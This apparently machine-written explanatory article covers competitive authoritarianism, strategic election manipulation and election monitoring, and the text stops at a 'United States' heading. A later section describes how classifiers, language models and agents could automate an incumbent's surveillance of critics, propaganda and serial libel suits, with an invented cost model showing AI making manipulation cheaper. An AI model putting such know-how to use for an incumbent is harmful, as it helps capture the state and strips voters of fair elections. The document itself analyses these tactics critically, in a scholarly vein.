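# Competitive authoritarianism, strategic election manipulation and AI-assisted capture of the state

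## What are competitive authoritarianism and strategic election manipulation?

Competitive authoritarianism is a political regime in which opposition parties compete in real elections, and sometimes win, but the incumbent (the person or party holding executive power) abuses the state so heavily that the contest is unfair. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term in *Elections Without Democracy* (2002) to describe regimes in countries such as Serbia, Kenya and Peru. Strategic election manipulation is tilting an election in the incumbent's favour, mostly well before polling day, by methods that do not look like fraud. The comparative politics scholar Nancy Bermeo described it in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) as one of several ways democracies now decay.

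Both ideas come from the study of politics after the Cold War, when many one-party states and military dictatorships began to hold multiparty elections without becoming democracies. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Levitsky and Way counted 33 competitive authoritarian regimes in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020) counted 32 in 2019. Two-thirds of these were in Africa, but they also included Hungary, a European Union member that few observers had thought at risk a decade earlier. In October 2026 Levitsky and Way added the United States. Levitsky told Michigan Public (2026) that when they coined the term, they "never imagined that we would apply it to the United States". *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026) argues that the country became competitive authoritarian during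 Donald Trump's second presidency, though the change has been modest and remains reversible.

### The minimum conditions for democracy

Levitsky and Way define the regime by what it falls short of, so their account starts with democracy. They use a "procedural minimum", a test of how people choose their rulers that leaves aside how well those rulers govern. It has four conditions:

- elections are free, fair and competitive;
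- all adults can vote;
- the state broadly protects civil liberties, including freedom of speech, press and association;
- no unelected authority, such as an army, a monarch or a religious body, limits the power of elected officials to govern.

In 2010 Levitsky and Way added a fifth criterion, a reasonably level playing field between incumbent and opposition. This arguably falls under "free and fair elections", and they concede that most definitions imply it, but they list it separately for two reasons. First, skewed access to money and broadcasting does much of its damage between elections, so people who assess only the election often miss it. Second, some effective methods violate nobody's civil liberties. If a government's business friends control a newspaper, for example, the government has not attacked press freedom, at least on paper, as it would have by shutting the newspaper down.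 In *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* (2010), they go further and argue that in many regimes unequal access to resources, media and state institutions harms competition more than fraud or repression does.

Every governing party has some advantages, such as handing out jobs, spending money in districts it wants to win and getting on the news more easily. Levitsky and Way therefore call a playing field uneven only when officials widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, the abuse systematically favours the incumbent, and it seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. In their example, sitting members of the US Congress run on an uneven field in their home districts, but members of both major parties have that advantage.

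### The borders with democracy and full authoritarianism

A regime crosses from democracy into competitive authoritarianism when the incumbent's abuse of the state violates at least one of three things: free elections, civil liberties or a level playing field. Voting and counting in Botswana were reasonably clean, but Levitsky and Way still classify the country as competitive authoritarian because the governing party's advantages in money and media made the process as a whole unfair. The abuse was more direct in Ukraine in 2004, where fraud amounted to about a tenth of the vote, enough to change the result but not enough to make voting meaningless.

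Attacks on civil liberties often take a quiet form that Levitsky and Way call legal repression, the selective use of tax, libel, corruption or other laws to punish opponents. A case can be technically sound and still be repressive if the government chose the defendant for being an opponent. Their example is Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who owned the biggest oil firm in Russia. After he started funding the opposition in 2003, Vladimir Putin's government imprisoned him over taxes and took the firm's assets. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) explains that the method is dependable because investigators who look long and hard enough can almost always find some infraction, such as a mistake on a tax or mortgage form. Few of these cases need to end in conviction, because the legal bills, lost time and damage to reputation already punish the defendant.

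Competitive authoritarianism also differs from full authoritarianism, in which the opposition has no viable legal route to executive power. A fully authoritarian regime is "closed" if it has no national democratic institutions, as in China, Cuba or Saudi Arabia, and "hegemonic" if it holds elections whose outcome nobody doubts, as in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War. Levitsky and Way consider an election uncompetitive when the state regularly excludes major candidates, when repression or legal controls prevent opposition parties from campaigning in public, or when fraud is so massive that the official result bears almost no relation to what voters wanted.

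In practice, hegemonic and competitive authoritarian regimes differ in how uncertain their elections are. Officials in a hegemonic regime have little reason to worry before an election, while under competitive authoritarianism, according to *Competitive Authoritarianism*, "incumbents are forced to sweat". Levitsky and Way therefore disagree with Adam Przeworski, an influential theorist of democracy who called it a system in which parties lose elections. If Levitsky and Way are right, turnover (the replacement of an incumbent by an opponent through an election) does not prove that a country is democratic, because it also happens in unfair elections.

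India in 1977 is an extreme example. Indira Gandhi's emergency government had arrested more than 110,000 critics and activists over the previous two years, and many opposition leaders were still in prison when she called the election. A hastily formed coalition still beat her, as Levitsky and colleagues recount. In 2020, Levitsky and Way judged that Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán's hold on power appeared secure, but he lost the April 2026 election, as the editor of the Chinese translation of their article, *新式竞争性威权政体*, has noted. In Serbia, which was on the same 2019 list, a student protest movement also later won at the polls, according to Pavle Cicvarić in the *Journal of Democracy* (2026).

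Turnover does not always bring democracy either. In Zambia, Georgia and Madagascar, autocratic governments fell and new authoritarians replaced them. Levitsky and Way trace the fate of the regimes they studied to two main factors, ties to the West and the incumbent's organizational power. Regimes with dense Western ties became democracies. Elsewhere, the outcome depended on organizational power, meaning the strength and cohesion of the ruling party and of coercive agencies such as the police and army. Incumbents with a lot of this power stayed in office. Those without it were unstable, but their countries rarely became democracies.

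### Four arenas of contest

In 2002 Levitsky and Way named four arenas in which opponents can challenge, weaken and occasionally defeat an authoritarian incumbent: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media.

Elections matter most because they can remove the incumbent, as happened to the Sandinista government in Nicaragua in 1990. A legislature gives opponents a platform and some formal powers even while they are out of office, but a loss in another arena, such as the courts, can undo what they gain there. In Belarus in 1996, parliamentary opponents of President Alyaksandr Lukashenka used their powers to begin impeaching him, but the constitutional court stopped them. *Competitive Authoritarianism* treats the ruling as a step in Lukashenka's consolidation of autocratic rule.

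Courts give opponents a hearing before judges the government may not fully control, so governments work hard to control them. When Malaysia's ruling party split in the late 1980s, a packed judiciary settled the dispute in favour of the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad. The media arena consists of outlets that can still publish criticism, though they are usually punished for it. By 1997, Croatia's independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits.

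### Three parts of the playing field

The playing field refers to what each side brings to the contests in these arenas. Levitsky and Way single out access to resources, media and the law.

Resources are mainly money, but also include state buildings, vehicles and employees. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century, reportedly received a billion dollars in illicit state funding in the early 1990s. It admitted spending thirteen times as much on the 1994 election as the two main opposition parties combined. Although the voting was technically clean, the Mexican scholar Jorge Castañeda compared the election to a football match in which one side had eleven players plus the umpire and the other had six or seven.

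Access to media is uneven when opposition parties cannot reach most of the population. A government can arrange this simply by owning the television stations, but it can also happen when stations are privately owned. In Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma, the head of the presidential administration owned a popular private station and sent all the major stations written orders on how to cover events. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, private stations signed contracts with the state intelligence service that paid them up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of the opposition.

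Access to the law depends on who controls the courts and electoral commissions. Incumbents pack these bodies with allies, or bribe, blackmail and intimidate existing members. Disputes are then decided in the incumbent's favor, and officials can break other rules without fear of the consequences. *Competitive Authoritarianism* describes how Fujimori's control over Peru's judicial and electoral authorities secured legal approval for a third term in 2000, which the constitution probably did not allow.

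### Six varieties of democratic backsliding

Levitsky and Way describe a country's political system at a given time, while Bermeo studies how it changes. She focuses on democratic backsliding, the state-led weakening or removal of institutions that sustain a democracy. She considers the term so broad that it is nearly useless until broken down, and she divides it into six varieties.

| Variety | What happens | Trend up to the early 2010s | Example |
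|---|---|---|---|
| Classic coup | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive and set no end date to their rule | Declining | Thailand, 2014 |
| Executive coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution and takes full power in one sweep | Declining | Peru, 1992 |
| Election-day fraud | Officials or party workers stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Declining | Ukraine, 2004 |
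| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government and promise to hold elections and restore democracy | Growing share of successful coups | Fiji, 2006 |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected executive removes checks on its power step by step, through legal channels | Rising | Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan |
| Strategic election manipulation | The incumbent tilts the contest ahead of the vote without visible fraud | Rising | Hungary, 2014 |

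Bermeo's evidence is clearest on the decline of the executive coup. Five elected leaders carried one out in the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti. From 2000 to 2013, Niger was the only democracy to suffer one. Promissory coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. Their promises have usually been empty, and by late 2015 only Lesotho had seen a substantial improvement in political and civil rights after one. Bermeo's data series end between 2010 and 2014, so they cannot show whether the coups and frauds of the past decade have changed these trends.

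Executive aggrandizement often accompanies election manipulation. Bermeo says the defining feature of aggrandizement is that each change either passes some sort of vote or is decreed by a freely elected official, which lets the leader claim a democratic mandate for it. In 2010 Turkish voters approved two dozen constitutional amendments in a referendum, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

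All three kinds of coup in the table are seizures of power, meaning that someone takes or keeps executive power by breaking the rules that decide who holds it. Fraud large enough to reverse an election result arguably counts as one too. Executive aggrandizement and strategic manipulation are harder to classify, because the leader keeps those rules formally in force or changes them lawfully.

### The tactics of strategic election manipulation

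Bermeo names seven tactics. The examples beside them come from Levitsky and Way, mostly from *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*. Several concern Fidesz, Orbán's party in Hungary.

- **Hampering access to the media.** Fidesz banned campaign advertising on private outlets, which left television campaigning largely to biased state channels.
- **Using government funds for the incumbent's campaign.** Tens of millions of dollars in Russian government bonds went to Boris Yeltsin's re-election effort in 1996.
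- **Keeping opposition candidates off the ballot.** Nicaraguan authorities stripped one opposition party of its legal status in 2008.
- **Hampering voter registration.** Levitsky and Way put in this class more than a dozen US state laws on voter identification, which in their view make it harder for poorer and minority citizens to register and vote.
- **Packing electoral commissions.** Fidesz filled Hungary's National Election Commission with loyalists, after which virtually every official complaint about elections failed on a formality.
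- **Changing electoral rules to favour the incumbent.** Fidesz redrew districts to its own advantage and abolished the runoff round, which had helped weaker opposition parties.
- **Harassing opponents.** Ukrainian tax authorities routinely went after businesses that financed the opposition.

These tactics are "strategic" because of their effect on observers. The political scientists Emily Beaulieu and Susan Hyde wrote that foreign monitors are less likely to "catch or criticize" such methods than open cheating, and Bermeo adopts their phrase. The tactics rarely involve an obvious breach of the law, and some look like ordinary government business. Bermeo points out that established democracies also amend their electoral and media laws, so a critic who objects to a single amendment will have trouble proving a bad motive. The combined effect of the changes is usually stronger evidence. In Hungary's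 2014 election, Fidesz's share of the vote fell from 53 to 45 percent, but the party kept its two-thirds majority in parliament without outright fraud on election day.

### A process and a regime type

Strategic manipulation is something an incumbent does, whereas competitive authoritarianism is a type of regime. The two are easy to confuse because the tactics on Bermeo's list closely resemble the abuses that tilt Levitsky and Way's playing field. Bermeo states that backsliding may end in the breakdown of democracy or only weaken it. In *Unwelcome Change*, Waldner and Lust (2018) likewise separate the process of backsliding from a country's reversion to autocracy.

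Poland shows that a country can undergo democratic backsliding without becoming a competitive authoritarian regime. After winning power in 2015, the Law and Justice party set out to copy Orbán. It purged and packed courts, undermined the election commission's independence and took control of public broadcasting. Levitsky and Way nonetheless counted Poland as a democracy through 2019. They credit strong civic opposition, firmer resistance from the European Union than Orbán had met, and the party's failure to win the kind of majority that Fidesz used to rewrite the constitution. Because similar tactics can meet different obstacles, classifying a regime requires knowing how badly its tactics hurt the opposition as well as which ones it used. Scholars have devised scoring rules to judge this.

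Competitive authoritarianism can also exist without democratic backsliding or strategic election manipulation. Guinea and Uganda had no democracy to slide back from. They became competitive authoritarian by loosening hegemonic rule, which made politics more open for their citizens. Ukraine's competitive authoritarian government relied on plain ballot fraud in 2004, which Bermeo's definition of strategic election manipulation excludes.

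### AI-assisted capture and three kinds of AI system

AI-assisted capture occurs when an incumbent or a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain or keep control of the state without competing fairly for it. This includes gradually making elections less fair and seizing power outright, but not ordinary campaigning, such as using a chatbot to draft a party's leaflets.

The older tactics needed a lot of labour. Somebody had to write the daily orders to Kuchma's television stations, prepare hundreds of libel suits in Croatia and search the accounts of Ukrainian businessmen for mistakes. People doing this work have to be paid, and they can make errors, refuse or talk to a journalist. Three kinds of AI system could take over parts of this work.

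A **classifier** is a program that sorts things into categories. Its developers usually start with examples that people have labelled by hand, such as social media posts marked as critical of the government or not. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels, and the program can then score new posts. The same method works on faces, tax returns or entries in a voter register. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any item that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the government's critics, but also more people who have nothing to do with politics.

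A **language model** is a program that generates text and can hold a conversation. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. It can produce a speech, a news story or one side of a long private conversation, in many languages and in whatever tone the user asks for. An official can also use it as a classifier by describing a category in a sentence and asking which posts fit, without first collecting thousands of labelled examples.

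An **agent** carries out tasks. It is usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. The model picks a step towards a goal, a program executes it, and the model uses the result to pick the next step. In the libel suit example, a language model can draft the complaint once a lawyer has found the offending article, whereas an agent could search the newspaper's archive for statements a court might punish, draft a complaint about each, fill in the court's forms and submit them.

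## Why did rulers turn from ballot fraud to long-run manipulation?

Political scientists usually explain the turn as substitution. Monitors and independent vote counts made election-day fraud easier to catch, while foreign aid and prestige came to depend on clean elections. Incumbents therefore moved to tactics observers were less likely to notice or condemn. Parts of this argument are well supported, but scholars disagree about whether monitors caused the change.

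### How monitoring made fraud riskier

Hyde (2011) argues in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* that leaders who plan to cheat invite election observers because refusing them became worse than accepting them. As more governments invited observers, foreign donors came to treat a refusal as a sign that the election would not be democratic. In 2000, Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe barred some observer groups and kept changing the rules for the rest, but it did not ban them all. A total ban would probably have brought immediate sanctions.

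Getting caught was expensive too. Violence and fraud marred Mugabe's re-election in 2002, and within a month seven countries had imposed sanctions or suspended aid. By one estimate, Zimbabwe lost $4 billion in development aid over the following year.

Observers can also reduce fraud just by being present. For Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) sent 233 observers and gave each team a list of polling stations. The staff who wrote the lists knew almost nothing about how each area voted, so the assignment was close to random, and a consistent gap between visited and unvisited stations was probably due to the visits. Hyde found that the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, did worse at the stations observers visited. The observers did not stop all the cheating, and they reported significant irregularities at more than a tenth of those stations.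 Kocharian officially received 49.48 percent of the vote, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff.

Hyde ran a similar experiment with the Carter Center, an American monitoring group, in Indonesia in 2004. Few people expected fraud there, and the observers' visits raised the incumbent's vote. Hyde thinks polling staff followed the rules more closely when foreigners were watching, which unintentionally led some of the incumbent's more reluctant supporters to vote. Observers can evidently change a result for reasons unrelated to fraud, so the Armenian finding is persuasive partly because so much other evidence pointed to cheating.

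Watching polling stations does not stop officials from changing the totals afterwards. Foreign observers were already worried about this in 1966, and a solution emerged in the Philippines in 1986. A citizens' group called NAMFREL planned to collect the count from every polling station and compare its total with the one President Ferdinand Marcos's officials announced, but there were too many counts to add up quickly. Staff from the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, suggested a random sample of stations instead.

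In a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count, observers watch the count at a sample of polling stations and report the figures, which analysts use to estimate the national result and its margin of error. If the official result falls well outside that margin, somebody has probably altered the totals. The method helped to show that Marcos had lost in 1986, and it spread rapidly over the next few years. But it only detects tampering that happens after the stations have counted their votes. If party workers stuff the boxes beforehand, the false ballots are included in the sample too.

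### Moving away from polling day

Hyde argues that the further a tactic is from the casting and counting of votes, the harder it is for observers to detect it and show that it mattered. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega led a rule change that allowed a candidate to win the presidency with 35 percent of the vote, down from 45. He won in 2006 with 38 percent, and reputable monitors endorsed the election. Ortega was out of office at the time, so this was not manipulation by an incumbent, but it shows how a lawful rule change can decide an election that monitors still endorse.

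Other tactics look like incompetence. When an out-of-date voter register favours the incumbent, officials may have neglected it on purpose or lacked the money to update it. Observers cannot tell which from the register alone, so they will find it difficult to condemn the election without evidence of intent.

Monitoring organisations responded to these tactics in the early 1990s by starting to station long-term observers around a country months before the vote, and they later added audits of voter registers and studies of media coverage. Hyde calls this an "arms race", in which each improvement in monitoring gives incumbents a reason to find another method. She acknowledges that this part of her theory is hard to test statistically, and she supports it mainly with examples from the hundreds of observer reports she read.

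Incumbents can also invite observers who will praise them. Azerbaijan hosted a few Western organisations in 1998 and 2000, but by 2013 it hosted more than 20 groups of all kinds. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) found that when at least one mission criticised an election, another contradicted it 46 percent of the time. Its statistical model of flawed elections in 115 countries between 1990 and 2012 predicts about 12 protests, clashes or similar events afterwards when the observers who judge an election all criticise it, and fewer than two when their verdicts conflict. In a survey experiment in Turkey, people who read conflicting verdicts also had a better opinion of the election, and were less willing to support protests, than people who read only criticism. An incumbent with friendly observers may therefore get away with fraud that critical observers have seen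 and reported.

### Bermeo's figures

Bermeo measures the change with NELDA, a dataset on national elections from a project led by Hyde. Among elections that Western observers monitored in post-1975 democracies, the share in which those observers alleged vote fraud fell between 1991 and 2012. A second chart shows that two of the seven manipulation tactics she identifies, harassing the opposition and disqualifying its leaders, increased between 1991 and 2010.

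Professional election observers describe the same pattern. One diplomat said that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day", and a study of African elections found that ballot stuffing and false counts were relatively rare. But Bermeo also reports wide agreement that electoral misconduct overall has not declined.

The charts are weaker evidence than this agreement might suggest. They cover only monitored elections, so if observers started going to better-run elections, the fraud rate would fall even if no incumbent changed tactics. Fraud allegations also stay below about 14 percent of elections throughout, and the two manipulation tactics below 10 percent, so a few elections could noticeably change the result for a five-year period. Some of the rise in harassment may reflect better reporting, because long-term observers became common around 1995 and were then in the country to see it.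 Bermeo leaves open why fraud declined, and lists changing norms, monitoring and parallel vote counts as possible reasons.

### Did monitors cause the change?

Three studies suggest that they did, at least in part. Beaulieu and Hyde (2009) found that 63 percent of opposition boycotts took place when international monitors were present, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *In search of fair elections*. They argue that monitors push the incumbent towards subtler methods. The opposition then fears that observers will miss the manipulation and certify the result, which would be worse for it than an unfair election that nobody had endorsed.

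Hyde and Angela O'Mahony (2010) studied government spending, which an incumbent can use to buy popularity legally. As Yale Alumni Magazine's *Double-teaming the election cheats* reports, they compared the budgets of 94 countries around elections. The International Monetary Fund presses borrowers to limit pre-election handouts. Budget balances worsened by an average of 0.4 percent in countries with loans from the Fund and by twice as much in countries without them. This shows that outside scrutiny can restrain pre-election spending, though it does not measure whether election monitors encourage such spending. Governments can also substitute fraud for spending. In 1996 Zambia's government kept to its agreement with the Fund and committed direct election fraud.

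The broadest of the three studies, by Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno (2012), covers 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012) reports their finding that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. In Armenia, one of their examples, the OSCE condemned the 2003 election. Kocharian's government then relied on biased media coverage and pressured public employees to campaign for it, and in 2007 the monitors gave Armenia a passing grade. If this pattern is general, monitoring may do some harm, because a government that controls the courts and the press can abuse that control long after the election.

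The political scientist Judith Kelley (2011), in *Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?*, rejects the idea of a trade-off. She first objects that monitors tend to go to troubled elections, which are also the ones that oppositions boycott. She therefore matched monitored elections with unmonitored ones that had similar levels of violence, earlier cheating and other problems. In the matched data, boycotts were less likely when reputable monitors were present, while less credible monitors had no clear effect. The same selection problem could affect Simpser and Donno's result, since countries that attract serious monitors may already be getting worse.

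Kelley also tested directly whether incumbents were replacing blatant cheating with subtler methods, using data she coded from the US State Department's human rights reports for 1975 to 2004. If they were, blatant cheating should be rare in monitored elections, and subtler irregularities should increase as it declines. She found neither pattern and concluded that "bad things go together". Nearly 27 percent of 419 monitored elections involved major cheating before the vote, on the day or both. Two-thirds of elections with major administrative problems also had major blatant ones. In 100 elections where a country cheated less blatantly than in its previous election, administrative irregularities usually stayed level or fell too, and the pattern was much the same with or without monitors.

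This is strong evidence against a simple swap, but Kelley and Bermeo classify the tactics differently. Kelley's "blatant" category includes media restrictions and the abuse of government resources, which Bermeo counts as strategic manipulation. An incumbent who stopped stuffing ballot boxes and took over the television stations instead would still be using blatant methods under Kelley's classification. Kelley partly deals with this by checking separately for a shift from election day to the months before it, and again finds no sign that monitors caused one. She accepts that her data would miss cheating that was truly hidden. Bermeo notes that Kelley agrees with other scholars that most election-related backsliding now happens before polling day.

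Kelley is also less optimistic than Hyde about how well monitoring works. According to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy (2012), where she teaches, her later research found at least some improvement in about half the countries that had hosted monitors. It also found that the gains were often short-lived and that politicians still cheated a quarter of the time while monitors were there. The decline in fraud that Bermeo describes is therefore probably real but partial, and monitoring is only one plausible cause.

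Bermeo's figures stop too early to show whether the trend continued after 2016. Batista's *Compared Autocratization* covers 35 countries that went from democracy to "electoral autocracy", meaning multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards, between 1990 and 2021. He separates leaders who undermined the election months in advance from those who manipulated it on polling day or afterwards. Because his dataset includes only countries where democracy failed, it cannot show how common fraud is in elections generally. Batista regards fraud as a last resort for leaders who lack the allies in other institutions to change the rules beforehand. If he is right, fraud should persist wherever incumbents are too weak to change the rules.

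### Why voters tolerate manipulation

Voters can punish an incumbent as well, and often do not. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, review a group of mathematical models that try to explain why. In one of these, by Milan Svolik, informed voters care about both policy and fair elections. Each voter is worse off the further policy is from what they want. If the incumbent manipulates the election by an amount *m*, between 0 and 1, each informed voter also suffers a loss of *m*². Such a voter will stay with the incumbent as long as

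**policy loss under the challenger − policy loss under the incumbent > *m*²**

For a moderate who likes both parties' policies about equally, the left side is close to zero, so even slight manipulation is a reason to abandon the incumbent. A voter who strongly dislikes the challenger's policies will put up with much more. Incumbents can therefore manipulate more in a polarised country, even if most citizens sincerely value fair elections.

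Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski reach a similar result without assuming that voters value democracy for its own sake. In their model, voters want good policy, now and in the future, and care about elections because they may need to replace the incumbent. If the incumbent is popular, voters do not expect to find anyone better and let him manipulate elections. An unpopular incumbent will probably lose a fair vote, so he has little to lose by manipulating it. Democracy is therefore at risk when incumbents are very secure or very insecure.

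Voters may also be unsure what a reform is for. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg model an incumbent who may be a "closet autocrat" or may only want to pass ambitious policies. Both types propose the same changes, so voters who strongly want those policies may re-elect an autocrat and regret it.

Parties sometimes restrain each other. In a model by Gretchen Helmke and colleagues, two parties have an equal chance of winning a fair election, and whichever holds office can improve its odds by tilting the rules. Each holds back because the other would retaliate once in office. This works only if the possible gains from tilting the rules are small and about equal for both parties. A technology that made incumbents much better at manipulation, or helped one party more than the other, could undermine this restraint.

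In 2019, Turkey's ruling party had Istanbul's mayoral election overturned after alleging irregularities. The rerun was a rare real-world test because the same candidates faced the same voters, so Svolik could estimate how much support the party lost by having the first result overturned. Most of the loss came from changes in turnout that favoured the opposition, and less from people switching sides. This fits the idea that partisans rarely cross over to punish their own party. However, every voter in Istanbul knew that the authorities had cancelled the first result, so the case provides little evidence of how people react to manipulation they may never notice.

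### The price of a tactic

The substitution argument is essentially about costs. An incumbent pays for the work a tactic requires and also runs the risk of punishment, so the price of a tactic is

**price = labour + (chance of exposure × penalty)**

Labour includes staff, money and time. The penalty is whatever follows exposure, such as lost aid, protests or lost votes. Multiplying the penalty by the chance of exposure gives the punishment the incumbent can expect on average.

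Suppose, in invented units, that fraud requires labour of 1 and carries a penalty of 20. Manipulation requires labour of 6, but it carries a penalty of 10 and has only a 10 percent chance of exposure.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Price of election-day fraud | Price of strategic manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Few monitors: 10% chance of catching fraud | 1 + (10% × 20) = 3 | 6 + (10% × 10) = 7 |
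| Monitors and quick counts: 50% chance of catching fraud | 1 + (50% × 20) = 11 | 7 |
| The same monitoring, with AI doing most of the work of manipulation | 11 | 2 + (10% × 10) = 3 |

Fraud carries a smaller burden of labour and expected punishment than manipulation until the chance of catching it reaches 30 percent, when both tactics total 7 units. Above that point, manipulation has the smaller total. AI widens the gap by reducing the labour of manipulation from 6 units to 2. It can do little to reduce the total for fraud, because 10 of the 11 units are expected punishment. In this example, AI also lowers the total for manipulation to what it was for fraud when there were few monitors, so incumbents who are not closely watched might take up manipulation as well.

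Different assumptions would change these results. Batista considers fraud costly as well as risky, because it requires a network of people around the country who are willing to commit crimes. If the labour for fraud cost 5 instead of 1, the two tactics would cost the same even with few monitors. Friendly observers, by contrast, could make fraud cheaper. If they halved the penalty to 10, the total cost of fraud under close monitoring would fall from 11 to 6, less than the cost of manipulation without AI.

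The formula also leaves out how many votes each tactic delivers. An incumbent who fears losing may use both, as many appear to do in Kelley's data, so cheaper manipulation might add to fraud rather than replace it.

AI could also change the chance of exposure. Automation reduces the number of potential whistleblowers, but it can leave digital records of what officials asked for. If those records raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 50 percent, AI-assisted manipulation would cost 2 + (50% × 10) = 7, the same as manipulation without AI.

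## How do scholars decide that competition has become unfair?

Because scholars cannot measure fairness directly, they compare a government's conduct with a list of abuses, ask experts to rate the country, or count outcomes such as how often incumbents lose. Each method involves some judgement, and different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same country. The United States is currently the most disputed case.

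### Levitsky and Way's scoring rules

Levitsky and Way set out their scoring rules in an appendix to a 2006 draft of *Competitive Authoritarianism*. The scorer first rules out full authoritarianism by checking that the country holds national multiparty elections and that party bans, fraud or repression have not made them uncompetitive.

The scorer then confirms that the country meets the minimum conditions on voting rights and unelected powers, and looks for nine kinds of abuse. If the scorer finds even one, the country is competitive authoritarian; otherwise it is a democracy.

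| Group | Kind of abuse | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair elections | Barring candidates | Authorities occasionally stop major candidates from running |
| Unfair elections | Abusing the vote | Scholars or non-partisan observers report intimidation, manipulated voter rolls, ballot stuffing or some false results |
| Unfair elections | Obstructing campaigns | Violence against activists, abuse of laws on public meetings, or areas the opposition cannot enter |
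| Unfair elections | Tilting the electoral contest | Partisan electoral authorities, or highly unequal access to media or money |
| Violated civil liberties | Harassing the media | Frequent libel or tax cases, threats, closures, censorship, or pressure to fire journalists |
| Violated civil liberties | Harassing critics and civic groups | Surveillance, police raids, political prisoners, abusive tax cases or physical attacks |
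| Uneven playing field | Turning the state on opponents | Incumbents systematically use state institutions in ways that seriously inhibit the opposition |
| Uneven playing field | Unequal media | Biased state outlets dominate, or the incumbent's allies own, bribe or extort private ones |
| Uneven playing field | Unequal resources | The ruling party makes wide use of public employees and state property, or officials punish businesses that fund the opposition |

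Because one kind of abuse is enough to make a regime competitive authoritarian, the category contains very different regimes. The draft condenses the nine kinds of abuse into seven columns of scores. Serbia has a mark in all seven for the early 1990s. Taiwan has only two, for media and resources, but its ruling party owned a $4.5 billion business empire and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. By 2007 Taiwan had no marks and counted as a democracy, while Haiti still counted as competitive authoritarian because it had one.

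Armenia and Belarus show where Levitsky and Way draw the line between competitive and full authoritarianism. In 2007 both countries had marks in every column, but Belarus had a double mark for abuse of the vote. Of the 35 countries, they scored only Belarus as fully authoritarian that year. The double mark evidently stands for fraud so extensive that voting means little.

The line between competitive authoritarianism and democracy depends more on judgement, because democratic governments sometimes violate rights too. In 1970 American soldiers killed four students during a protest at Kent State University. Levitsky and Way cite the killings as a violation that did not make the United States undemocratic, because such events were infrequent and did not seriously hinder the opposition. Two scorers can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether an abuse was "frequent" or a handicap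 "serious".

Levitsky and Way also changed their own list. The 2006 draft includes Ethiopia among its 35 cases, but *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) has Botswana instead. Many scholars regard Botswana as one of Africa's oldest democracies, so its classification depends heavily on how much weight a scorer gives to money and media.

Their 2002 article had offered a quicker rule of thumb for the other border. A president re-elected with more than 70 percent of the vote usually faces no real contest. But a vote share reflects popularity as well as abuse. A well-liked president could win 70 percent fairly, while Fidesz needed only 45 percent to keep its two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament. The later rules are based on how the incumbent treated the opposition, regardless of the size of the victory.

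### Rival categories

The political scientist Andreas Schedler uses a broader category, "electoral authoritarianism", for regimes that hold multiparty elections but violate freedom and fairness so systematically that the elections become instruments of authoritarian rule. It includes both competitive regimes, such as Malaysia, and hegemonic ones, such as Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War, where nobody doubted who would win. *Competitive Authoritarianism* defends the narrower category by arguing that governments and oppositions behave differently when the opposition might win.

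V-Dem, a Swedish institute that monitors democracy worldwide, has a similarly broad class called "electoral autocracy". If an incumbent tightens control until the opposition has no chance of winning, Levitsky and Way would reclassify the country from competitive to hegemonic authoritarianism. V-Dem would still class it as an electoral autocracy, though its numerical scores may fall.

Broad labels can also group countries whose problems have little in common. In 1992–93 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave El Salvador, Latvia and Ukraine the same combined score and called all three "partly free". Only Ukraine was competitive authoritarian by Levitsky and Way's rules. Latvia failed the condition on voting rights because it denied citizenship to people of Russian descent, and El Salvador failed the condition on unelected powers because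 its army limited the elected government.

Del Río, in *A 'cat-dog' called electoral autocracy*, measured how often four datasets agreed about which countries were electoral autocracies between 1980 and 2002. Two of them classify regimes by their institutions, chiefly the quality of elections. The other two start from who governs, and count party-based regimes that hold multiparty elections for the legislature. Del Río used Scott's π, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

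**π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

If two datasets agreed on 80 percent of cases and chance alone would produce 70 percent agreement, π would be (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1. Across all four datasets, del Río found a π of only 0.34. He describes this as a 34 percent probability of agreement, but the raw agreement must have been higher, because π excludes the agreement expected by chance.

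Agreement was higher between datasets with the same approach, at 0.56 for those based on institutions and 0.65 for those based on who governs. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the term means, but scholars who share a definition still apply it differently. At least three of the four datasets agreed on a case in only 23 of 96 countries, most clearly in Cameroon, Malaysia and Singapore. A finding about "electoral autocracies" in one dataset may not hold for the countries another dataset gives that label.

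### The United States

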